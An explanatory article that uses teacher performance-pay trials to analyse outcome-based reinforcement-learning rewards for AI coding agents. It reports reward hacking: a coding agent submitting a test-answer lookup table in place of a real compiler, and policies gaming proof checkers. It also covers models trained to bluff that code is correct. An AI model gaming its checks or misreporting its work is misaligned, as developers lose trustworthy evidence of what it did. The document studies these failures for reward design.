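# What teacher performance-pay experiments reveal about outcome-based rewards for AI agents

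## Paying teachers for test scores and training AI agents on outcomes

Under teacher performance pay, part of a teacher's income depends on how their students do, most often on test scores. Governments in Chile, Israel, Brazil, the United Kingdom and several American states have tried versions of it, and since the 1990s economists have tested it in field experiments, some covering hundreds of schools. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an AI model makes many attempts at a task, a program checks each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that passed. Developers use RLVR to train agents that write software, because a computer can check code by running tests on it.

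Paying teachers for test scores and training AI agents on outcomes both use an outcome-based reward, which is pay or a training signal that depends only on a measured result and not on how the teacher or agent achieved it. In both cases, the measured result stands in for the designer's true goal. A school system wants children who can still read and calculate years later, and a software company wants programs that work.

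### A typical bonus scheme

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, describe a scheme that ran in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. The schools were small, with about 80 students and three teachers for five grades. A regular teacher earned around Rs. 8,000 a month, a salary that rose with experience and rank and had no component for performance. Outside examiners tested the children in mathematics and in Telugu, the local language, at the start of the 2005 school year and again at the end. The bonus followed from the difference:

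The bonus was Rs. 500 for each percentage point of gain in the average score above 5 points, and there was no bonus if the gain was 5 points or less.

A class whose average rose by 11 points therefore earned its teacher Rs. 3,000, or roughly 3% of a year's salary. The designers aimed for an average bonus of that size, which is common in such trials. They deducted five points because the first test came just after the summer holiday, when children have forgotten some of what they knew, so part of any rise would have happened anyway. In half of the bonus schools, each teacher's bonus depended on that teacher's own students. In the other half, all the teachers received the same bonus, based on the whole school's average.

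Much of the design was meant to protect the measurement. A child who took the first test but missed the second was counted as having a gain of zero, which discouraged teachers from keeping weak students away. Examiners verified who was taking the test, and the tests were graded the same day at a supervised central location. The rules did not cover the teaching itself, so the formula would pay a teacher the same for raising the average by explaining fractions better, coming to work more often or drilling the class on likely questions.

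A threshold scheme instead pays the teacher for each student who passes a fixed mark. A pay-for-percentile scheme ranks each student against others who started at the same level and pays the teacher according to those ranks.

### Measuring what a scheme does

Scores in schools with bonuses may rise because of the bonuses, because the state printed better textbooks that year, or because the keenest schools volunteered. Random assignment separates these explanations. In Andhra Pradesh, the researchers picked ten schools in each of 50 *mandals*, the lowest tier of the state's administration. Within each mandal, they drew lots to give two schools individual bonuses, two group bonuses, two an extra teacher, two a cash grant and two nothing. Each group therefore had 100 schools spread evenly across the mandals, so local conditions affected all five groups alike. The schools with an extra teacher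 or a grant also let the researchers test whether similar money would have done more if spent on something other than bonuses.

All the schools in the comparison took the same tests and received the same unannounced visits, so being observed could not explain a difference between them. The researchers did not announce the bonuses until after the first test. A teacher who knew about them would have had a reason to let the class do badly on it.

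Trials in different countries use different tests, so their raw scores can't be compared directly. Researchers therefore report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and a gain of 0.5 SD moves the same student to about the 69th. An effect in SD doesn't show what students learned, because it describes only their standing on one particular test.

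That gap matters most when the test decides someone's pay. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, use the term score inflation for score gains larger than students' improvement in mastery would warrant. Researchers usually look for it by comparing the rewarded test, which determines the bonus, with an audit test, which measures much the same knowledge but carries no reward or a much smaller one. In the United States, they have most often used the National Assessment of Educational Progress as the audit test, because it is a broad national test that teachers rarely prepare students for. If scores rise on the rewarded test but stay flat on the audit test, much of the rise probably does not reflect learning.

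Test scores can rise without a matching gain in learning because any test covers only a small sample of a subject. Koretz and Béguin distinguish two ways teachers can exploit this. In reallocation, a teacher drops topics that the test leaves out and spends the time on topics it includes. Students get better at the tested topics, but their scores no longer represent how well they know the rest of the subject. In coaching, a teacher focuses on details of the test that don't matter in themselves. One preparation book for a Massachusetts exam advised students to memorize the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, since questions on the Pythagorean theorem generally had whole-number answers. Both are forms of teaching to the test, which means putting more effort into raising scores on one particular test than into learning in general.

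Neal (2013) points out in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that a testing agency can compare this year's fifth-graders with last year's only if it already knows how hard some of the questions are. Agencies often get that knowledge by reusing questions, and a fifth or more of a given year's questions may come from the year before. This makes it easier for a teacher with a copy of the old test to drill the class on the answers.

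Audit tests have weaknesses too. The second test may cover somewhat different material, and students who know that it has no consequences may not try. Also, not every unrewarded test is an audit test. Muralidharan and Sundararaman tested science and social studies, for which they paid no bonus. Those results help show whether teachers neglected other subjects, but not whether students with higher mathematics scores had learned more mathematics.

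### One round of training on a coding task

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly released family of language models. Earlier training on human feedback scored each answer with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaced the reward model with a checking function. *CodeMidas* (2026), by Ye, Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Xiaomi and several universities, describes a recent version in enough detail to follow a single round.

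A round starts with a prompt. To make the prompts, Ye and colleagues took working open-source projects and had AI agents remove one piece of functionality and describe what it must do. The removed code was typically about 140 lines long. The policy receives the description and the rest of the project. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next step, given everything that has happened so far.

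The policy then makes 32 separate attempts at the same task. In each attempt, it can read files, edit them and run commands for up to 500 turns. The attempts differ because the policy chooses its steps partly at random.

When an attempt ends, the verifier, which can be a program, test suite or judging model, examines the agent's output and returns the reward. Ye and colleagues used a test suite, which they kept out of the agent's reach until grading, and a reward of 1 or 0. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simple teaching version that takes up less than a page. It saves the code and the tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, including when the program takes longer than three seconds. Some developers grade more finely. According to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), that model's rewards on programming-contest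 tasks depended on the share of hidden tests passed.

The last step adjusts the model. Ye and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which compares each attempt with the average of its group:

advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of all attempts at that task.

If 8 of the 32 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one has −0.25. The procedure changes the model's internal numbers to make the steps in passing attempts more probable and the steps in failing ones less so. It applies the same advantage to every step of an attempt, whether or not the step helped. If all 32 attempts pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the adjustment. Ye and colleagues discarded tasks that a strong model always or never solved, both for this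 reason and because such a pattern can be a sign of broken tests.

They ran this procedure on 5,545 tasks. The model then improved on all five outside benchmarks they tried, none of which shared tasks with the training set. On DeepSWE, for example, the share of tasks solved rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. The benchmarks served as an audit test, and the result is good evidence that a pass-or-fail signal alone can teach a model skills that apply beyond the tests it trained on.

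### Verifier errors and reward hacking

A verifier can accept a bad output (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops the Qwen models, explains that false positives reinforce incorrect behavior during training and false negatives penalize correct behavior. For example, the team found tests that required the output to repeat a spelling mistake from the original program, so a correct solution without the mistake would fail.

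Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that does not serve the true goal. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) recorded an unusually clear case in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, and withheld a second set that only combined features the specification already described. One task was to write a compiler for the programming language C, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the computer and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. It then submitted, as its compiler, a program that looked up the right output in that table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

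Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the lookup table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. The case shows that selection by score can favor a worthless program over a genuine one, but not what RLVR does to a model, since no training took place. Zhao and colleagues also warn against treating every gap between visible and hidden test scores as cheating. Deliberate exploits were rare in their data. More often, the agent had built features that worked individually but failed in combination, much as students may be able to answer each type of exam question but not a problem that combines two.

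A stricter verifier helps, up to a point. Some programs can check a mathematical proof that code meets its specification for all inputs, which no finite set of tests can establish. But *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that a policy can cheat even these programs, most simply by making the checker assume what the policy was supposed to prove.

### Where the comparison comes from

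Economists studied how test-score pay could misdirect teachers' effort long before anyone trained a coding agent. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even where they could measure output, and they opened with the American dispute over test-score pay. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill basic skills. Using a model in which an agent divides effort between activities, some of which the employer can measure better than others, Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the opponents could be right and that a fixed wage can be the best contract available. The effect of a bonus depends heavily on the effort norm, which is the effort an agent supplies without one. When the norm is low, a bonus can add more effort,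 and there is less existing effort for it to divert.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the argument to AI by treating a reward function as a contract. A complete contract would fix the agent's pay for every action in every circumstance, and economists have long accepted that nobody can write one. The parties cannot think of everything, drafting takes time, and some things that matter cannot be described or checked well enough to enforce. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found a counterpart for each difficulty in reward design. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, nobody foresaw that it would circle around the targets collecting points and never finish the race. They concluded that designers should expect rewards to be faulty as a rule and plan for it.

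They drew a more specific lesson from Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a teacher. The designer of a self-driving car can easily reward a fast and legal trip, but it is hard to reward the courtesy that keeps traffic moving. Strongly rewarding a fast and legal trip may make the car less courteous, so it may be better to reward speed less strongly than possible, or to leave some easily measured outcome out of the reward.

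They also distinguished people from machines. A human agent has its own interests, whereas a designer sets an AI system's goal, and with the AI system conflict arises only when the stated reward differs from what the designer meant. People also consider things their contract leaves out. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, because breaking it could mean a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Language models have since learned from a great deal of human writing, which ought to help. The compiler case suggests that this is not enough, since the agent that delivered the lookup table had already shown that it could write a real compiler.

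Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offered an analogy and ran no experiments. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework. Wang and Huang (2026) have since formalized it in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, proving that an optimized agent will neglect whatever its evaluation leaves out. The proof assumes that the agent behaves as if it were dividing a fixed amount of effort to suit the evaluation. Only experiments can establish how closely a trained model fits that description.

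The teacher trials are experiments with real rewards, and often with audit tests, but their subjects are people. Some of their findings depend on the structure of the reward, such as what a test covers, the shape of the reward formula or the noise in a score. Those findings have a fair chance of holding for anything that moves towards higher scores, including AI agents. Findings that depend on fatigue, professional pride or the need for a salary are unlikely to carry over, because a training update changes an agent's policy directly, whereas a bonus gives a teacher a reason to act differently.

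Many findings could apply to AI agents or only to people, depending on what caused them. A process reward, which rewards steps or conduct such as attendance instead of the final result, may work because conduct is easier to observe than learning, or because people resent a reward they cannot control. Average scores may improve through a selection effect, in which different people enter or stay in the profession but no one changes how they teach. When a bonus has no effect, the score may have been too noisy to reward good teaching, which would also concern designers of AI training, or teachers may not have cared about a 3% bonus.

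## Why rewarding a measured result can lower the unmeasured one

A bonus can lengthen a teacher's working day, and it can change what the teacher does with it. The multitask model of Holmstrom and Milgrom keeps track of both effects. Muralidharan and Sundararaman, who ran the Andhra Pradesh trial, state a version that needs only three equations:

learning: H = f1·t1 + f2·t2

score: P = g1·t1 + g2·t2

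wage: w = s + b·P

The teacher spends t1 hours on good teaching and t2 hours on drilling, which covers anything aimed at the exam itself. Each hour of good teaching adds f1 to learning (H) and g1 to the score (P), while each hour of drilling adds f2 to learning and g2 to the score. The teacher earns a salary s plus a bonus b for each point. Learning and scores also vary randomly, but this doesn't affect the argument. The school system wants H but sees only P, so it can pay only for P.

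A bonus for test scores can lower learning when an hour of drilling adds more to the score than an hour of good teaching, but less to learning. The good hour earns the teacher b·g1 and the drilling hour earns b·g2, so drilling pays better however small the bonus is. Raising the bonus only gives the teacher a reason to work more hours; drilling still pays better. Drilling can also turn into fraud. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave students in her geography classes answers to the statewide basic-skills tests to improve her performance rating.

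### One bonus, two classrooms

Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 1 unit of learning (f1 = 1) and 0.5 points to the score (g1 = 0.5), while an hour of drilling adds 0.2 units of learning (f2 = 0.2) and 1 point (g2 = 1). Without a bonus, one teacher teaches well for 10 hours a week and another for only 1 hour. A bonus leads both to drill for 10 hours.

| Before the bonus | Learning and score before | Learning and score after |
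|---|---|---|
| 10 hours of good teaching | H = 10, P = 5 | H = 2, P = 10 |
| 1 hour of good teaching | H = 1, P = 0.5 | H = 2, P = 10 |

The same bonus cuts learning by four-fifths in one classroom and doubles it in the other because the teachers' effort norms differ. As Neal pointed out, where the norm is low, even a bonus that encourages poor methods can leave students better off. In this example, the break-even norm is 2 hours. More generally, a switch to drilling raises learning only if total hours grow by more than the factor f1/f2. That factor is 5 here, so the hard-working teacher would have to drill for more than 50 hours a week to raise learning.

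A school system that saw only the scores could not tell the two classrooms apart, because both scores rose to 10 points. Checking the test beforehand would not have helped either, because until the bonus arrived the score was exactly half of learning in both rooms, a perfect correlation. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that base pay on something other than what the employer wants. He showed that they generally fall short of the best possible incentives, even for an agent who does not mind risk, and that their efficiency depends on how the measure relates to the employer's objective. In the classrooms, the relationship that matters is between changes in the score and changes in learning. Moving an hour from teaching to drilling raises the score but reduces learning.

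The example exaggerates how sharply teachers respond. It gives every hour of drilling the same value, so a teacher who does any drilling does it all day. If the tenth hour of drilling added less to the score than the first, a teacher trying to raise the score would split their time between the two activities, and learning would fall by less.

### When the best bonus is zero

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a home renovation to prove their result about fixed wages. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The proof assumes that the builder is content to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus, and will divide those hours as the owner likes. It also assumes that the job is worth nothing to the owner if the builder gives no attention to the unmeasured qualities.

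If the owner offers a bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder has a reason to spend every hour on finishing on time, and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for punctuality does no better, because the builder then ignores the schedule and works fewer hours. The best contract is a fixed wage, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

It is a strong assumption that the rewarded job is worthless. Drilling in the classroom example does teach children something, which is why the bonus could help the one-hour teacher's class. If drilling taught them nothing, no number of extra hours would justify it. Much of the dispute over test-score pay therefore depends on how much students learn from test preparation and how much good teaching they were already getting, both of which differ from place to place.

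A further question is whether time spent on one task really comes at the expense of another. Holmstrom and Milgrom work out the best bonus for a teacher who covers basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it cannot. If the teacher does not mind risk, their formula reduces to:

best bonus = value of more basic-skills teaching − value of the higher-order teaching it displaces.

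If basic-skills and higher-order teaching compete for the teacher's time, the best bonus after subtracting the displaced amount can be very small. It can even be negative, which in theory means the school should pay for lower scores. Teachers could collect that payment without doing any work, so in practice the best bonus is zero, even when the test measures basic skills perfectly. If teaching basic skills instead makes higher-order teaching easier, as when children who read fluently are easier to teach to write, the displaced amount is negative and the best bonus goes up. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found gains in subjects that earned no bonus, which suggests that the competition for time was not severe in rural India.

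Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose splitting the job. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught higher-order thinking, a bonus for basic skills could not take time away from higher-order thinking. They conclude more generally that employers should put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, and pay for performance mainly in the first.

### An AI agent with a fixed amount of effort

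Wang and Huang carry the multitask model over to AI agents. They describe the quality of an agent's output as a list of separate dimensions, such as factual accuracy, brevity and the user's satisfaction. The designer gives each dimension a true weight w, and the evaluation system gives some of them a reward weight r. The agent spreads a fixed budget of effort over all the dimensions according to what Wang and Huang call effective weights:

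- for a dimension that the evaluation covers: λ·r + (1 − λ)·w
- for a dimension that it misses: (1 − λ)·w

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent's behavior is driven by the reward rather than by the designer's goal, which the agent may have partly absorbed. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

The distortion index is a dimension's effective weight divided by its true weight. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the reward weights user satisfaction at twice its true weight, accuracy at half its true weight and admitting uncertainty at zero. The index is then 1.5 for satisfaction, 0.75 for accuracy and 0.5 for admitting uncertainty, and the predicted result is an agent that flatters users. A designer could calculate the index before releasing a system. If the reward comes from a neural network, the designer can read the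 reward weights from the network's gradients. For a test suite or another closed system, Wang and Huang suggest changing the output a little at a time and recording how the score changes.

The paper's central theorem is that every dimension the evaluation misses gets no more effort than an ideal agent would give it, and usually less. The proof of this part holds under its assumptions. But the benchmark is an ideal agent with the same effort budget, whereas a school considering a bonus compares it with how its classrooms are now. The agent in the theorem always uses its whole budget, so a reward can redirect effort but never add any, and the model therefore can't represent the one-hour teacher.

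The index can also mislead when effort is limited, because the agent may underinvest in an evaluated dimension whose index exceeds 1. Wang and Huang infer that it overinvests in every such dimension. For example, if three equally valuable dimensions have indices of 10, 2 and 0.5, and quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the indices. The dimension with an index of 2 then receives about 4% of the effort instead of the ideal third. The reward overweights this dimension, but the agent neglects it because the first dimension has far more weight.

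A larger problem is the assumption that each unit of effort improves only one dimension. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a student graded on a test and homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points on the test, an hour of copying answers from the internet adds 3 on the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 on each. Studying raises either mark more slowly, but if the two count equally and their points are added together, it earns 4 points an hour against 3 for cheating or copying. A student who cares only about the grade will therefore spend every hour studying.

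Kleinberg and Raghavan prove exactly when a teacher can find weights that have this effect. In the classroom case, the condition is

(studying ÷ cheating, on the test) + (studying ÷ copying, on the homework) ≥ 1,

where each term is a ratio of points per hour. Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, so suitable weights exist. If studying added only 1 point to each mark, the sum would be 2/3 and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could get the student to study. Wang and Huang acknowledge that unmeasured qualities may benefit from effort spent on measured ones, but hold that underinvestment persists unless the link is perfect. The studying student is a counterexample, since learning is not perfectly linked to either mark. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) draws the same parallel between AI systems and the economics of multiple tasks, where effort on one task can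 make effort on another either more costly or less.

### Whether more tools mean worse evaluation

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows when agents get more tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a database. Each tool can go wrong alone or in combination with another. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 things to evaluate and 20 tools give 210. Each new tool takes the developer about as much work to add as the last one, but more work to test, because it has to be tested with every existing tool. Unless the evaluation budget grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of quality it covers falls towards zero.

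The hidden-test failures that Zhao and colleagues recorded give some support to the worry about combinations. The budget assumption is weaker, because it requires separate resources for every dimension. A single test that runs a finished program from start to finish can fail because of an error in any of a hundred interactions. Wang and Huang reply that such a test returns a single number and so gives feedback on only one dimension. But in their model the designer's goal is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent rewarded with exactly that sum would neglect nothing. A single score can therefore cover many qualities if it drops when any of them is missing.

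Even if coverage does shrink to nothing, it does not follow that hacking grows "without bound". Wang and Huang derive that conclusion from the premise that distortion always rises with the share of quality left unmeasured, which their central theorem does not establish. In their model, an agent that receives no reward at all would follow the designer's goal perfectly. Distortion can also fall as coverage shrinks, for example when dimensions are equally valuable, returns are square-root, λ (the weight the agent puts on reward) is 0.5, and the reward pays double for whatever it covers. The agent then achieves about 87% of what an ideal agent would with a quarter of the dimensions covered, but 98% with one in a hundred covered, because so few rewarded dimensions divert little effort from the rest. The conclusion is more plausible for an agent that responds almost only to reward. With λ = 0.95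 and the same 1% coverage, the agent achieves about 34% of the ideal.

Wang and Huang ran no experiments, but they describe one that would test the claim. Researchers would give the same base model larger and larger sets of tools and measure the qualities that the evaluation leaves out.

### Honest answers against unchecked ones

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a piece of code was correct, using a reward with a deliberate gap. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the code failed, which a program could confirm. No finite set of tests can confirm the answer "correct". The reward gave a fixed amount *b* for "correct" without any check, and an amount *r* for "buggy" with an input that exposed a bug. On a faulty program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *r* only if the input works,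 which happens with probability *p*.

The bluff plays the part of drilling, and the comparison is just as simple. An honest attempt earns p·r on average and a bluff earns b. GRPO favors answers that beat their group's average, so it makes bluffs more likely whenever b is greater than p·r. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predicted that honesty would survive if p·r/b was above 1, with p measured before training. (Many versions of GRPO also divide by the spread of rewards in the group, which moves the threshold. Theirs did not.)

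They tested this in seven conditions, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Two conditions used code, and four used logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They could check either answer exactly in these puzzles, but still rewarded an unproved "yes". The last condition used school mathematics, where the safe answer was "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if, at the end, the model gave the honest verdict at most 20% of the time, and as surviving if it did so at least 60% of the time.

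No run above the predicted threshold, a ratio of 1, ended in collapse. In six conditions, Bottman and Oblomkov found a ratio at which every run collapsed and a higher one at which every run survived. The threshold fell between those ratios in four conditions and just above the higher one in the other two. This is a good result for a prediction with no adjustable constants, though not always a precise one. For both code models, the two ratios were 0.95 and 2.0, with a single run at each.

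Like the teacher who switches to drilling, the collapsed models kept an ability that the reward had taught them not to use. They could still tell the cases apart. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity to detect whether a conclusion followed from the facts. In the ten collapsed models trained from the easier puzzles, the same classifier still ranked a true "yes" case above a true "no" case 92–99% of the time.

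### Why some runs below the threshold recovered

The teacher model assumes that an hour of good teaching always adds the same amount to the score, but in training, honest attempts can improve with practice. This helps explain why honesty survived in some runs at ratios below 1. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier puzzles, all four runs at first drifted towards bluffing, then came back and ended 68–85% honest. By then the success rate of honest attempts had risen from 77% to 86–87%, enough for honesty to earn more reward than bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because honest attempts must become good enough to earn more than bluffing before they become too rare to learn from.

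To test that explanation, the researchers ran a control that rewarded honest answers by lottery. The chance of winning equaled the model's success rate before training, so the average reward started out the same as with a real check, but getting better at finding proofs didn't increase it. They compared nine pairs of runs below the threshold that differed only in this respect. Five of the nine runs with a real check survived, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

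Bottman and Oblomkov also built a model of the race and recorded their predictions before the results were in. For harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, they gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 training steps. They expected every lottery run to collapse and the checked runs to stay more honest than the lottery runs even without recovering. None of the three checked runs recovered. They ended 20–47% honest, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery runs. The checked runs were more honest, as predicted, but three runs are a weak test of the estimated chance of recovery. If the true chance had been 30%, all three would still have failed about a third of the time.

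The experiment also shows that the assumption of separate dimensions can fail badly in a neural network. The same parameters produce every answer, so training on one question changes the answers to others. Learning to call correct programs "correct" made the models call faulty programs "correct" too. As a result, honesty fell before recovering in runs somewhat above the threshold. It fell only from 99% to between 84% and 94% on the easier puzzles, but nearly to zero on code.

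Raising the reward for finding bugs caused the opposite problem. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs after training, down from 80% and 74% before. The larger reward for one kind of right answer lowered performance on the other through the network they share, not by taking working time away from it. At a ratio of 2, both models did about as well on correct programs as they had before training.

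### What takes the place of effort

A teacher's working hours are limited and tiring, and beyond some point a school must pay for more of them. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is limited compute. Each attempt has a maximum length, so steps spent checking the work can't be used to write it. Training imposes a second limit because the probabilities of a policy's possible actions add up to 1, so making a bluff more likely makes some other action less likely.

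Fatigue and the wish to be somewhere else have no obvious counterpart in AI agents. Researchers who want effort to carry a penalty for an agent usually have to add one themselves. For example, in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), one agent can look up information at a penalty to itself, while most of the benefit goes to the next agent in the team. Results from such a game depend on the penalty the experimenters set, so they are not evidence that models naturally avoid effort.

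This changes the effect of a reward's size. A school can offer a larger bonus to get longer hours. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's fixed-budget model, multiplying every weight in the reward by the same factor has no effect, because only the weights' relative sizes matter. The threshold in the honesty experiments likewise depends on the ratio of r to b.

A teacher on a fixed wage still works up to the effort norm, whereas a model that gets the same reward for every attempt stays as earlier training left it. The nearest equivalent of the effort norm is therefore the behavior a model brings to the training run. Unlike a teacher's habits, that behavior is directly changed by the reward. A teacher who drilled for a bonus can go back to teaching when the bonus ends, but in the runs furthest below the threshold, at most 3% of verdicts were still honest at the end, which left training very few honest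 verdicts to reinforce.

Neal's point about low norms applies only partly to AI models. A weak model has much to gain from practice and little to lose, but its low success rate also means that honest work earns little reward. Bottman and Oblomkov compared two versions of one model on the harder puzzles. Both started out more than 94% honest, but one had first trained under a reward given only for proved answers, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. Both were then trained under the same reward, which gave a successful honest answer 1.39 times as much as a bluff. The better-trained version stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs, while the other fell to 4–15% before partly recovering. The extra training had also weakened the push towards "yes" from puzzles where "yes" was the right answer, so the higher success rate may not explain the whole difference. Still, a bonus can do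 the most harm to a teacher who already works hard, whereas in this experiment the model that was already better at honest work was safer to reward.

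## How much performance pay raises test scores

In the multitask model, a bonus can raise or lower learning, depending on how hard teachers already work and how they spend the extra hours. Trials can't measure learning directly, but they can measure how bonuses affect test scores. In the United States, the average effect is very small.

Pham, Nguyen and Springer (2020), in *Teacher Merit Pay*, combined the results of 37 studies, 26 of them American. The American studies showed an average gain of 0.043 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to just short of the 52nd. Fryer, Levitt and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing*, list the averages by place and subject:

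| Average effect (SD) | United States | Other countries | All studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.043 | 0.113 | 0.053 |
| Mathematics | 0.050 | 0.215 | 0.067 |
| Language | 0.029 | 0.173 | 0.040 |

Outside the United States, the overall average is lower than the average for either subject, presumably because the three averages are calculated from different sets of results.

Only 11 of the 37 studies were experiments. Fryer had earlier averaged only American experiments and found effects of 0.022 SD in mathematics and −0.006 SD in reading, neither of which he could distinguish from zero. For comparison, Fryer and colleagues cite estimates that a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises mathematics scores by 0.15 to 0.24 SD in a year. The average American bonus scheme raises scores by between a fifth and a third as much.

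These averages combine trials with very different results. A small bonus in India produced some of the largest gains on record, while a much larger one in Tennessee produced almost none.

### Large gains from a small bonus in Andhra Pradesh

The Andhra Pradesh trial compared 200 schools with bonuses to 100 without. After one year, students in the bonus schools scored 0.15 SD higher in mathematics and Telugu combined. After two years, they scored 0.22 SD higher overall, 0.27 SD higher in mathematics and 0.17 SD higher in Telugu. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found gains of at least 0.1 SD among students at every starting level, so teachers had not raised the average by concentrating on a few children.

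The researchers also checked whether the scores overstated what students had learned. Between 10% and 18% of the questions had appeared in an earlier test in the project, so teachers could have drilled students on them. But after two years, students in bonus schools led by 3.9 percentage points on new questions, almost as much as the 4.3 points on repeated ones. About 30% of the questions were "conceptual" and tested a skill in an unfamiliar form. The rest were "mechanical" and followed the format of textbook exercises. The bonus schools did better on both kinds, and the two gains did not differ significantly. The conceptual questions counted towards the bonus, so they were not an audit test, but drilling textbook exercises would have prepared students poorly for them.

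Students in bonus schools also scored 0.11 SD higher in science and 0.18 SD higher in social studies, although the bonuses didn't depend on those subjects. Teachers may have worked harder in every subject, or better reading and arithmetic may have helped students learn the other subjects. The second explanation seems more likely, because students in bonus schools no longer scored higher in science or social studies once the researchers accounted for each student's progress in mathematics and Telugu.

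The bonus formula guarded against some kinds of manipulation. Measuring second-year gains only from the previous year's final score could have tempted teachers to let scores fall one year and earn a bonus for the recovery the next, so the formula set the target at the higher of the two previous scores. A student who missed the final test in the second year counted as having lost five points, and no student who took it could count as having lost more, so teachers had nothing to gain by keeping a weak child at home. Students dropped out of testing at similar rates in bonus and comparison schools. The researchers found two cases of cheating in the second year and excluded them from the results.

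Individual and group bonuses did about equally well in the first year, with gains of 0.16 and 0.14 SD. By the end of the second year, the gain was 0.28 SD with individual bonuses and 0.15 SD with group ones. If the two schemes were equally effective, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence that individual bonuses worked better was suggestive. Muralidharan's five-year follow-up, *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (2012), strengthened that evidence. Children who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses finished 0.54 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.35 SD ahead in language, and the effects of group bonuses were smaller throughout.

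Bonuses also raised test scores more than the same money spent in other ways. Schools that received an extra teacher or a cash grant gained about 0.09 SD over two years, at a cost of Rs. 10,000 per school per year. Individual bonuses cost about the same and produced three times the gain. A bonus scheme also needs independent testing, which would add roughly Rs. 5,000 per school per year. Even with that cost included, individual bonuses raised scores about twice as much per rupee.

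It is less clear what the teachers did differently. On unannounced visits, observers found 25% of teachers absent in bonus schools and 23% in comparison schools. They found 42% actively teaching in bonus schools and 43% in comparison schools. But when interviewers asked how teachers had prepared students for the final tests, 16% in bonus schools said they had held extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5% in the other schools, and 30% said they had given practice tests, compared with 14%. The teachers said this before they knew their results, and most of the activities they mentioned were associated with larger gains among their students. The observers sat in on lessons for half an hour during the day, so they would have missed classes held after school.

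So teachers put part of their extra effort into preparing students for the test, and students apparently still learned more. Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that test preparation and good teaching may be similar in India, where exams dominate schooling. In the multitask model, this would mean that an hour of drilling teaches nearly as much as an hour of good teaching, so a bonus that shifts time from one to the other would do little harm.

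Another trial, reported in *Teachers' Pay for Performance in the Long-Run*, followed high-school students into adulthood. By age 28 to 30, those whose teachers had been eligible for bonuses had completed an extra 0.25 years of university education. They earned less at first, while more of them were studying, and more later. Better results in the school-leaving exams accounted for much of this. Such results help students get into university even if the students know less than their scores suggest, so it is clearer that the bonuses benefited students than that they improved learning.

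### Almost no gain from a large bonus in Nashville

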